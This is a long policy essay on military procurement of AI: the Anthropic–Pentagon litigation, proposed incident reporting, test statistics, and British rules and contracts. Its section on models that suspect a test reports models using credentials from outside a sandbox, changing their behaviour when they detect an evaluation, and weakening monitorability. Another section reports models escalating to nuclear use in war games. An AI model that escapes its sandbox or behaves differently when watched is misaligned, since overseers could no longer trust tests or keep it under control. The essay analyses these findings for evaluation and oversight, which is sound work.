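The two courts can both be right because the statutes use different terms. An American company negotiating in the open is hard to describe as "an adversary", but it is plainly "any person". It is harder to say whether training a model to refuse certain tasks, and telling the customer about it, counts as manipulating the product. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of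 threat. This criticism seems fair, since a developer's decision about how its own product should behave fits oddly in a list with sabotage and stolen data.

The courts disagree more directly about the Constitution. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin had seen retaliation in some of the same events, partly because she was also considering Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott. Those are very hard to explain as purchasing decisions, while the narrower exclusion is easier to defend. But according to Bot Mutiny, the majority took the Pentagon's reasons largely from a memorandum by Michael, and Lin had found direct evidence of retaliation in Michael's complaints about the press.

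The majority was satisfied with the procedure, finding that the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards. Anthropic had an answer to its request for reconsideration by 4 June, three months after the exclusion. The statute allows such a delay only for an urgent security need. It is hard to see what was urgent on 3 March, since the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic the next day and planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

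### Where the exclusion stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

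It is unclear whether the government has appealed against Lin's August ruling. It appealed against her preliminary order in April, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit decided the other case.

For now, neither the § 3252 designation nor Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic is in effect. The agencies covered by Lin's ruling may not enforce Trump's order against the company. The § 4713 exclusion remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. A company that makes army boots may use Claude for customer emails, but a contractor may not put it into a targeting tool for the Pentagon.

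Several civilian agencies cut Anthropic off within days of Trump's order, but parts of the government were soon working with the company again. In April, after Lin's preliminary order, Amodei discussed uses of the new Mythos model with senior White House officials. According to press reports around that time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started to use Mythos. So had NASA, which had earlier ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services.

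### What a supplier can still refuse

Both courts leave a company free to turn down a contract, and Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon is free to buy elsewhere. The courts differ over what the government may do to a supplier that refuses. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a company that refuses a contract term can lose its place in other firms' defence products as well as its own contract.

*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling makes contractors' position more uncertain. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests, so a later dispute over a blocked task could put either company in much the same position as Anthropic. The majority ruled on particular facts, including an argument during a live operation, and a later panel could limit the ruling to similar facts.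 But a company deciding whether to object to a new use will probably not want to risk becoming the test case.

Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets by itself, or whether the military may lawfully use AI to search purchased data about millions of Americans. Excluding Anthropic removed a supplier whose contract limited the Pentagon, but it did not solve the problem that Katsas and Rao raised about black boxes. Other private companies trained the models that replaced Claude, and the Pentagon still has to find out how those models behave.

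## What a military buyer can learn about a model's behaviour

A developer usually knows far more about its model's faults than the military that buys it. In October 2026 two US senators, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, put forward a bill that would make large AI contractors share some of that knowledge with the Pentagon. Congress has not passed it.

### What suppliers would have to report

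The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, those companies would have to:

- describe their security measures and who has access to the model's weights and training
- disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted without a prompt or behaved in other "concerning" ways
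- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them
- report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days

The seven days begin when the company discovers that a problem is "material", meaning important enough to report. A company could therefore spend two months deciding whether an odd result matters and still report it on time.

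The $100 million threshold may also leave out some important suppliers. If it counted only money committed, it would have missed OpenAI's 2025 award, under which the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million. A developer whose model reaches the Pentagon inside another company's product, as Claude did through Palantir, may have no large Pentagon contract of its own.

Without such reports, a buyer learns about a model mostly from its own use, and rare faults take a long time to appear. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in a million requests, and the division with the convoy tool sends it 100 requests a day. The division would wait about 27 years, on average, to see the mistake. A developer that receives millions of requests a day from all its customers could see it within hours, if it was looking. The buyer also cannot see what happened during training, or whether somebody stole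 the weights. An enemy with a stolen copy could search it for weaknesses at leisure.

Incident reports can change a risk assessment even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low previously. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

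A House proposal from June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), was much weaker. It called only for guidance on insider threats and stated that no contractor would have to follow it. The guidance would have covered small suppliers too, because the proposal had no money threshold, but a company with something to hide could have ignored it.

The military also has to report a model's mistakes to its developer, which cannot see them on a closed network. One headquarters may not hear what another has found. The incident repository proposed by a Senate committee could reduce this problem.

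### How much a clean test proves

Reports cover only faults that somebody has already noticed. The buyer has to test the model to look for others, and can use simple arithmetic to work out the most that a test can prove.

Suppose testers set a model *n* tasks and find no serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, because they can rule out anything higher with 95% confidence. For small failure rates, the answer is about 3/*n*. (The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.)

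| Clean trials | Failure rate is below about | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate | Time to grade 100 answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 3 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 30 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 300 days |

These rates are upper limits, and the real rate may be far lower. But a model that fails once in 100 uses has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If testers find a failure and the developer fixes it, rerunning the same 300 tasks without a failure does not establish the limit in the first row of the table, because the developer now knows the tasks.

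Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends on the job. It probably is for an officer who reads summaries of supply reports. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. At that pace, a 1% error rate in proposed targets would give reviewers ten wrong targets a day.

The trials also have to be independent. A model that misreads an intelligence report will probably misread it every time, so testers may learn little more from three hundred questions about the same ten reports than from ten questions. Similarly, every headquarters using the same model can make the same mistake at the same time, whereas an analyst's bad habit affects that analyst's own work.

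To measure how often a model fails, someone must also know the right answer to each task. This is easy when the task is to identify a tank in a photograph. If the task is to choose the best of three plans, experienced officers may disagree, and then there is no failure rate to measure. A second AI model can grade answers much faster than people can, but it makes errors too and may share some with the model it is grading.

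### New versions and unfamiliar battlefields

The table applies only to the version the testers tried. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. A team grading 100 answers a day would have finished fewer than 7,000 of the 30,000 it needed before the new model arrived, and would then have had to start again.

Test results from before an update are still of some use. Testers can give the old and new versions the same saved tasks and read only the answers that differ. If 2% of 30,000 answers change in substance, reviewers have 600 to check, which takes less than a week. This is a good way to find out what the update changed, provided the team graded the old answers properly.

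An outside test may not cover the version on sale. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and elsewhere calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early". A buyer should ask exactly which version was used for each test result.

A supplier-run service also involves more than one model. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 to approved customers and offers the same underlying model, with stricter filters, to everyone as Claude Fable 5.2. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that when a filter blocks a request to Fable about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers it. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. A change in the filters can therefore change which model answers,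 and a buyer who tests without the filters would miss that change.

Test results can stop being valid when a model is used on a new battlefield, even if the software hasn't changed. Suppose a division tests its convoy tool in summer and finds no failures, then moves somewhere with deep snow. If only 5% of its requests now involve untested conditions, but the tool gets a fifth of those wrong, its overall failure rate is 1%, which more summer trials would not have revealed.

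Failures are harder to predict when an enemy causes them than when the weather does, because an enemy will try different decoys until one works and then use it everywhere. The failure rate in random trials is a poor guide to these failures, so testers also need people who deliberately try to fool the model.

### Models that suspect a test

The arithmetic also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use, but a capable language model may change its behaviour if it detects signs of a test.

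Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Pogorelec reports, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the new model as low. But Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

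The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of a model before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during automated audits to estimate how often awareness of a test affected a real choice. The estimate was 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from the system card, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the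 awareness changed the model's behaviour. A buyer needs that estimate more than a figure for how often awareness had an effect.

Suppose a model thinks it may be in a test in 96% of trials and, in the worst case, always behaves well when it thinks so. Only 12 of 300 clean trials would then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and 12 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. The testers would need about 7,500 trials to bring that limit back down to 1%. AISI's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. If the model is equally suspicious during ordinary work, its good behaviour in tests may well carry over.

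One danger for armed forces is that a model which mistakes a real crisis for an exercise might give bolder advice than it would if it believed people could die.

A military buyer has one advantage over the developer in testing a model, which is its large stock of real requests. Testers on a closed network can replay past requests to a new model or slip test cases into the daily work. These tests look far more like real work than invented scenarios do. But testers need to take care when running them through live systems, so that nobody acts on a fake target.

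The buyer can also monitor the model after the tests. It is now common to have a second AI model review the first one's actions and the reasoning text it writes while it plans. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's announcement, finds that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A ministry that plans to rely on a monitor should at least secure access to the reasoning text in the contract and retest the monitor with each new model.

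Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Both are reasons for a buyer to be cautious about applying one version's test results to the next.

### Language models in simulated crises

Most tests of this kind concern computer work. Researchers have also studied military planning by putting language models in charge of fictional countries and watching what the models did.

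Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, eight invented nations, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 turns. Every turn, each nation chose from 27 actions, from sending a message to launching a nuclear attack. The researchers tried three starting points (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each one ten times with each of five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

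All five models in the experiment escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose to about two and a half times its starting level even in the calm scenario. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from the raw version of GPT-4, which a sensible ministry would not install. The models are now so old that the results are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment's design influenced later work.

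The experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared people with language models the same year in *Human vs. Machine*. They had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and asked the models to simulate the same teams. The models agreed with the experts on much of the overall strategy, but they could be more aggressive, and their choices changed considerably when the scenario did.

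Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

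At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model surrendered or made a concession, although eight of the options allowed it. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks on the other country were rare. Nuclear threats provoked the opponent more often than they made it back down.

The most useful result for a buyer is probably the effect of a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and won none of them. When it knew which turn the game would end on, it became much more aggressive and won three-quarters of the games. Testers who had run only the open-ended games would have called the model cautious. In a report on the Senate bill, Vincent also cites research in which models acting as military decision-makers favoured rapid escalation under time pressure.

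Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton University, responded to the study in New Scientist. Zhao thought countries would be reluctant to bring AI into nuclear decisions, and Payne agreed. But Zhao said planners might have stronger reasons to rely on AI when they had very little time, and suggested that models may not understand the stakes as people do.

Headlines about the 95% deserve some caution. The figure comes from 20 of only 21 games, and even if the games were independent, the true share could be as low as 76%. All the games also used the same rules, which rewarded gains in territory and included accidents that could push an action further than the model had chosen. Payne had no human players under the same rules for comparison. The models may also have treated the exercise as a game and taken more risks than they would with real stakes. Developers have since released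 newer models that might behave quite differently.

As far as outsiders know, the military does not let language models make such decisions either. To learn how a model's advice affects the officers who make them, researchers would have to run a simulated crisis, give the advice to only some of the officers, and compare the two groups' decisions. The models' own moves can show a tendency in the advice, such as never proposing a concession, but not whether a general would follow it.

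A ministry could still learn a lot from cheap versions of these experiments. It could run the same crisis 50 times before and after each update, change one detail at a time, and see whether the recommended action changes. If a model recommends waiting when the prompt gives it a week but striking when it has an hour, commanders should know that before they use it in an emergency.

### Who tests models for defence

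The Army, Navy and Air Force are responsible for most testing inside the Pentagon. Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that a Pentagon manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. This is hard to guarantee with a frontier model, because its developer may have trained it on much of the public internet, including published tests and their answers, and may not give the buyer a full list of the training data.

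Each service also sets its own standard of proof, as there is no joint rule on how many trials are enough, which statistical methods count or which attacks testers must try. If the Air Force approves a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy does not have to read the test results before adapting the model for ships' turbines. Some repeat testing is useful, since a turbine at sea runs in a different environment. But the services are using scarce testers for work that a shared standard could partly avoid. Courtney adds that security authorisation routinely takes three to six months, far longer than Hegseth's 30-day target for new models.

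In section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, Congress told the defence secretary to set up a team from across the department by June 2026 to assess AI models. The team's framework for assessing them must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The department's independent testing office, which Hegseth cut back in 2025, mainly deals with weapons.

The main civilian tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently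 been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House.

Being closer to the president could bring the centre money and attention. It could also make it awkward to publish a bad result about a company the administration favours. Secrecy is less of a problem for the Pentagon than for the public, because one agency can pass a confidential report to another. But outsiders can't point out a weak test if they can't see the methods.

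The centre depends on the developers' goodwill. In June, when Banks asked the administration to include the risk that AI systems could improve themselves without people, Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) described federal testing of frontier models as voluntary. The centre's recent public work is also not closely related to military planning. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI published its first benchmark under a partnership with the centre in October, a test of chemistry risks. Scale also sells AI to the military, so the government should be careful about letting it help set the tests for competitors' models.

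The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent institute, announced a separate evaluation platform in July. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the platform will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Unpublished data like this would help meet the Pentagon's independence rule, because developers cannot train models on questions they have never seen.

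Private evaluators depend on the access each developer allows. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access to the model, including its visible reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR worked without pay and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. The evaluation concerned the model's ability to do AI research, so an officer would learn nothing from it about how the model reads intelligence reports.

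The Pentagon can insist on access more easily than an unpaid evaluator can. Before it signs a contract, it could demand access to the exact version it will receive, the model's visible reasoning and the developer's record of known failures, with enough time to run its own test cases. It could also require that government testers be free to publish or share their results without the developer's approval.

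## Britain's rules for buying military AI

Britain already has a standing rule that requires military buyers to demand some of this evidence. The rule is in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936 after its number in a series of internal publications. It covers an AI system from the first idea to its disposal. The ministry has published the first part, the directive, but has not released the second, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, to the general public.

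### Whom the directive binds

JSP 936 binds the ministry's own staff, including researchers, buyers, testers and the people who use the finished system. It calls compliance a shared endeavour with suppliers, but they have to meet its requirements only if a buyer writes them into the contract.

The directive covers a wide range of AI, including software that recognises objects in surveillance images, language models for personnel work and tools that plan logistics, so it would cover the convoy tool. It leaves out search engines, predictive text and ordinary office assistants whose output carries little risk. For older systems, it only recommends compliance as far as possible.

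Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the extra risk. The cover note describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the tools staff would need to comply with it did not exist yet. That description is honest, but it also gives buyers in a hurry an excuse for not meeting the requirements.

British policy requires meaningful human control, which the Ministry of Defence says comes from "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry does not list which systems meet this standard. It thinks compliance depends on how a system does its job rather than what the job is, so it expects that most weapon ideas could comply with the right design. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, wants to ban some weapons outright.

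### Named officers and five levels of risk

Each of the Ministry of Defence's main organisations, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. All had done so by the time of the officers' 2025 report, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These officers make sure AI projects have proper checks. When a system moves from its developers to the organisation that will use it, that organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. If the AI comes from abroad, the officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy.

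Teams rate every use of AI as minor, moderate, major, severe or critical, according to how likely harm is and how bad it would be. An organisation can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to defence-wide bodies, such as the committee that approves investments. Critical risks go to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. AI that helps to apply force gets special attention, as do novel or contentious uses.

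The rating measures the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended", so it could be too low. Before the Minab strike, officials reportedly ignored their software's warnings about old intelligence. A British team rating similar software in advance could have counted those warnings as a safeguard and sent the project to a less senior official. Teams could avoid this by counting a safeguard only after testing it with the people who will use it.

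Staff must halt a project that is causing severe harm and take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. But whether they can carry on without the system depends largely on what the ministry bought.

### What a supplier has to prove

The ministry must have as much confidence in AI it buys from a company as in AI it builds itself. Buyers must make suppliers show that they have the people, processes and experience the job requires. If a product contains another company's software, the supplier must give convincing reasons why that software does not undermine confidence in the whole product. The ministry also requires documents showing where all the training and test data came from.

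That last requirement is very hard to meet for a frontier model. A small British firm that builds a planning tool on Gemini cannot document data that Google does not disclose. A strict reading of the rule would exclude most frontier models. In practice, a team would probably adapt the rule and do more of its own testing, which JSP 936 anticipates when a supplier's evidence falls short. The team would learn more about the model's answers from this testing, but little about how Google made the model.

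The directive is less strict about the rights a buyer needs later. It only recommends that buyers consider long-term access to data, algorithms and models, and who owns them. Without such rights, the ministry may be unable to repair a model or give it to another company to maintain.

The ministry must also set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with more confidence where failure would be worse. One possible benchmark is the performance of whatever the AI replaces. JSP 936 gives the example of route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when people planned the routes. To apply this to the convoy tool, a headquarters would need to know how often its own planners chose a bad road, and it may have no record of that.

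### The AI Model Arena

In November 2025, the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced a pilot platform where suppliers can try their models on defence tasks. The ministry's Defence AI Centre developed the platform with the British company Advai. The ministry aimed to open it by March 2026 and was using it for a purchase by September.

The Arena tests performance, reliability, robustness and security, which roughly cover whether a model does the task well, does it consistently, copes with unusual inputs and resists attack. The Arena can assess up to 100 models at once. A small firm without a sales department can therefore show that its model works, and the ministry can compare every model on the same task.

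According to Goussac and Boulanin, an independent way to test suppliers' claims is a basic requirement of responsible procurement. The Arena partly meets this requirement, but it is only an initial screening, with fuller tests to follow before deployment. The ministry also says the Arena will eventually give the same insight as more intensive methods in much less time. Buyers who believe this may be tempted to shorten the later tests.

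In CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), Di Cooke points out that the Arena has no permanent status and no defined process for using its results in checks on deployed models. For example, a buyer could learn in the Arena that a model performs poorly in fog, but the unit using the model might never find out.

### One purchase, from requirement to update

On 3 September 2026 the Ministry of Defence's notice *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* opened an Arena competition for software that recognises military objects and will go into autonomous drones that operate in a swarm. A copy of the notice on Stotles, a tender tracker, gives the value as £2.5 million.

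The requirement came from Taskforce RAID, which the prime minister launched to get AI to British forces faster, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. A unit with that goal is not the most likely to ask whether a job needs AI at all. Goussac and Boulanin want buyers to ask that question, and warn that close cooperation can let companies shape what the military thinks it needs. The ministry has the most freedom at this stage, when it could still decide, for instance, that the swarm may find targets but not attack them.

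In the notice, the ministry asks for "strong model performance" without giving a figure, and promises to give details of the data and scoring at a session for suppliers. A good specification would set separate limits for different mistakes. If ten of 1,000 test images showed ambulances, a model could get all ten wrong and everything else right, and still score 99%.

The tender has three stages. From 16 September to 11 October, suppliers compete on their models' performance as well as their written proposals. The successful suppliers then work with military users from 14 to 30 October.

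Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that a tender should separate mandatory conditions from features that earn extra points. The mandatory conditions would break the law of war down into criteria that testers can check, and any product that could not meet them would be excluded. Products that are easier to explain or audit would score higher. With a single combined score, a fast, cheap model could win despite a poor record of recognising ambulances. Allenhöfer's employer might benefit from such a system, but the argument is sound, because a company that pays for careful testing will lose to one that doesn't if buyers reward only price and speed.

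The ministry plans to start the third stage in early 2027 with the suppliers it has selected. By then they will have worked with its users and its data, which will give them an advantage over any newcomer. The ministry therefore needs to settle the contract terms before it depends on these suppliers. If a supplier improves its model with images from British exercises and owns the result, the ministry may later have to pay for improvements that its own soldiers made possible.

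To test the software before accepting it, the ministry needs images the supplier has never seen. JSP 936 requires separate data for training, for the developer's tests and for an independent check. Because suppliers receive more and more realistic data during the competition, somebody has to keep enough back for the acceptance test. Testers must also try the software in the actual drone, whose camera may shake or have a lower resolution than the one that took the test images.

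Updates could change the software's purpose. The ministry intends to add other sensors and "multiple layers of decision-making behaviour", so software that at first only labels vehicles could become part of a machine that decides which of them to attack. JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after retraining, but testers can run these only if the supplier delivers each version early enough. The contract should set a deadline for each delivery.

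### When a retrained model needs a new legal review

Britain must also review each new weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, to determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so lawyers can start long before delivery. They might conclude that commanders may use a drone swarm against armoured vehicles in open country but not near a town.

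Goussac and Boulanin point out that the treaty does not define "new". Repainting a rifle does not make it a new weapon, but retraining a drone's AI model can change the drone's behaviour considerably without changing its appearance. One danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on something new gets worse at something it used to do well.

Suppose the enemy starts hiding armoured vehicles under branches. Engineers retrain the swarm's software on new images from the same valley, and it finds many more of them. But it now mistakes one ambulance in 50 for an armoured vehicle, and the lawyers approved the weapon on the basis of the old version's error rate of one in 1,000.

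Allenhöfer thinks a state must repeat the review once a system has changed beyond a certain threshold. The contract should require the manufacturer to cooperate with repeated reviews and make any changes those reviews call for. Without such a term, the ministry could be legally required to examine the new version without having a right to the evidence it needs.

The right threshold is harder to identify. For technical approvals, Cooke suggests a faster route for routine updates, including retraining on new data from the same operating conditions. A new design, a new environment or a change in the level of risk would count as material. The faster route is practical because a unit that updates its software every month cannot wait for a full review each time.

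Retraining the system to recognise the hidden vehicles could look routine under these criteria until someone measured how it affected the recognition of ambulances. Test results would therefore be a better trigger for legal review than the type of update. Testers could run every new version on the same saved images and send it back to the lawyers if errors about legally protected people and objects rose above an agreed limit.

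### "Human control" written twice

Suppose the ministry buys the complete swarm and wants an operator to approve every target. If it writes the requirement as a principle, such as "Humans must keep meaningful control of the swarm's attacks", any supplier would sign, and the two sides might discover only after an accident that they understood it differently.

An invented contract term for the same requirement could read like this:

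- **Duty:** No drone attacks a target that the operator has not confirmed. Every drone breaks off when the operator cancels the attack or the radio link fails.
- **Threshold:** Drones break off within two seconds of a cancellation and within five seconds of losing the link. The failure rate in each case is below 0.2%, with 95% confidence.
- **Test:** The ministry's testers run 1,500 trials with cancelled attacks and 1,500 with a jammed link, using the exact software for delivery in a simulator. They see no failures, then repeat a sample with real drones. They do all this again before any new version enters service.
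- **Remedy:** If the swarm fails, the ministry may refuse delivery, and the supplier has 30 days to correct the fault at its own expense. After a second failure, the ministry may cancel the contract and recover its money.

The second version requires the ministry to make a decision that it could avoid under the principle. A drone that breaks off when it loses its link is much less useful against an enemy that jams radio signals. If the ministry will not accept that drawback, it should say so before the tender, so that its lawyers and Parliament can debate a definite proposal.

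The term is also narrower than the principle. A swarm could pass every trial while giving its operator only three seconds to judge each target. The ministry could prevent that by adding a test in which crews working at full speed must reject at least 95% of the civilian vehicles that testers plant among the proposed targets. The supplier would object that it cannot answer for the ministry's crews. That is partly fair, because the ministry decides how much work to give each operator, although the supplier designs the screen. The two sides could agree in advance on the crews' training and the number of targets.

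Goussac and Boulanin urge states to publish their expectations in roughly this form, with acceptable error rates, levels of confidence and test methods. Britain has moved towards this with a handbook from the Defence AI Centre, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important guide to how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and support their claims about it.

### Palantir and the cost of leaving

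The drone competition is small and open to many firms. The ministry's latest agreement with Palantir, the American company behind Maven, is worth almost a hundred times as much and had no other bidders.

The Ministry of Defence said in *UK5*, a notice of 17 December 2025, that it would pay Palantir £240.6 million over three years from April 2026. The money buys licences and support for software that analyses data for decisions ranging from strategy to "live operational decision making". The software also works with NATO allies' Palantir systems. The ministry had been using Palantir's products for years, and an earlier deal was worth £75 million, according to ITPro's *MoD targets ‘integrated’ data-driven armed forces with £75m Palantir deal*.

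British procurement law allows an award without competition when changing supplier would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. The ministry said in its notice that only Palantir can license the underlying design or fully support it. Another supplier would have to rebuild the system and get new security approvals, and the ministry would have to retrain its staff during operations. These reasons are believable, since the Pentagon needed about six months to replace most of its use of Claude. But they all result from earlier purchases, and they will probably be just as strong when the agreement ends in March 2029 unless the ministry prepares an alternative.

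Ministers have mainly addressed a different concern, protecting data from foreign governments. When the Labour MP Jon Trickett asked how the ministry does this for data in Palantir's software, the defence minister Luke Pollard replied that all the data belong to the ministry and remain under its control, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK says military data remains sovereign under Palantir deal*. Pollard added that the ministry controls the system Palantir's software runs on, and that any change to the arrangements for the data needs the ministry's explicit consent.

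Control of that system is probably better protection than ownership. The CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, lets US authorities order American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. If Palantir has no access to the British data, it cannot hand that data over.

Neither protection makes it easier to leave a supplier. If the convoy tool ran on Palantir's software and the licence ended, the division would still own its routes and intelligence reports, but it could lose the screens its officers use every day and the connections between those records. Pollard may be right that Britain controls the data, but the ministry's own notice shows how much it depends on Palantir for the software.

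Progressive International's *The great Ministry of Defence-to-Palantir pipeline* (2026) reports that Palantir hired four former ministry officials in 2025, the last of them months before the new agreement. Critics it cites fear that such moves weaken Britain's control over its systems and democratic oversight of them. The timing does not show that anyone influenced the award, which the technical reasons alone could explain. It is still a problem if the people who best understand the ministry's dependence go to work for the company that profits from it.

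The Ministry of Defence signed its agreement with Palantir on 30 December, thirteen days after its notice. The ministry's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026) lists what it will measure every three months: the platform's availability, how quickly Palantir responds to problems, whether the platform meets the needs of particular programmes, and Palantir's social commitments, such as creating jobs. None of these indicators measures how long the ministry would need to switch to another supplier. The ministry could test this once a year by having another company take over a small part of the system, using only the data and documents that the contract entitles the ministry to have.

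The Army has taken a more flexible approach with ASGARD, its project for faster battlefield decisions. Ministry of Defence (2025) describes a framework that periodically reopens its list of suppliers, so a firm that misses the first round can join later. Cooke puts the framework's value at £900 million and the number of suppliers at 26, half of them small or medium-sized British companies. This gives the Army other suppliers to approach, although one firm's software may not be able to replace another's.

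### Gaps in the contracts and in the public record

Cooke attributes much of the problem to the ministry's standard contract conditions, which were written for an older kind of purchase. They cover patents, designs and technical documents, but were not designed for training data or model weights. A buyer who follows JSP 936's advice to consider training data and model weights therefore has no standard clause to use. Each team must negotiate its own, often with a company whose lawyers have done so many times.

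Many buyers also lack the knowledge to do this well. Parliament's Defence Committee found in 2025 that the ministry's AI experts had limited influence on purchases. The ministry has since developed a course called "How to buy AI", but Cooke thinks training cannot yet keep up with the number of purchases ahead. Contracts worth more than £20 million used to take an average of 6.5 years. Since April 2026, the ministry has had a three-month route for buying software and AI, so buyers will have less time to notice a missing clause.

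Cooke would also make suppliers disclose which models their products contain and in which countries those models run. Otherwise the ministry could buy the convoy tool from a firm in Leeds without learning that an American model on a server in Ireland generates the routes. An American export restriction could stop updates to that model. JSP 936 requires no particular contract term to prevent this, although it calls for buyers to assess foreign export controls.

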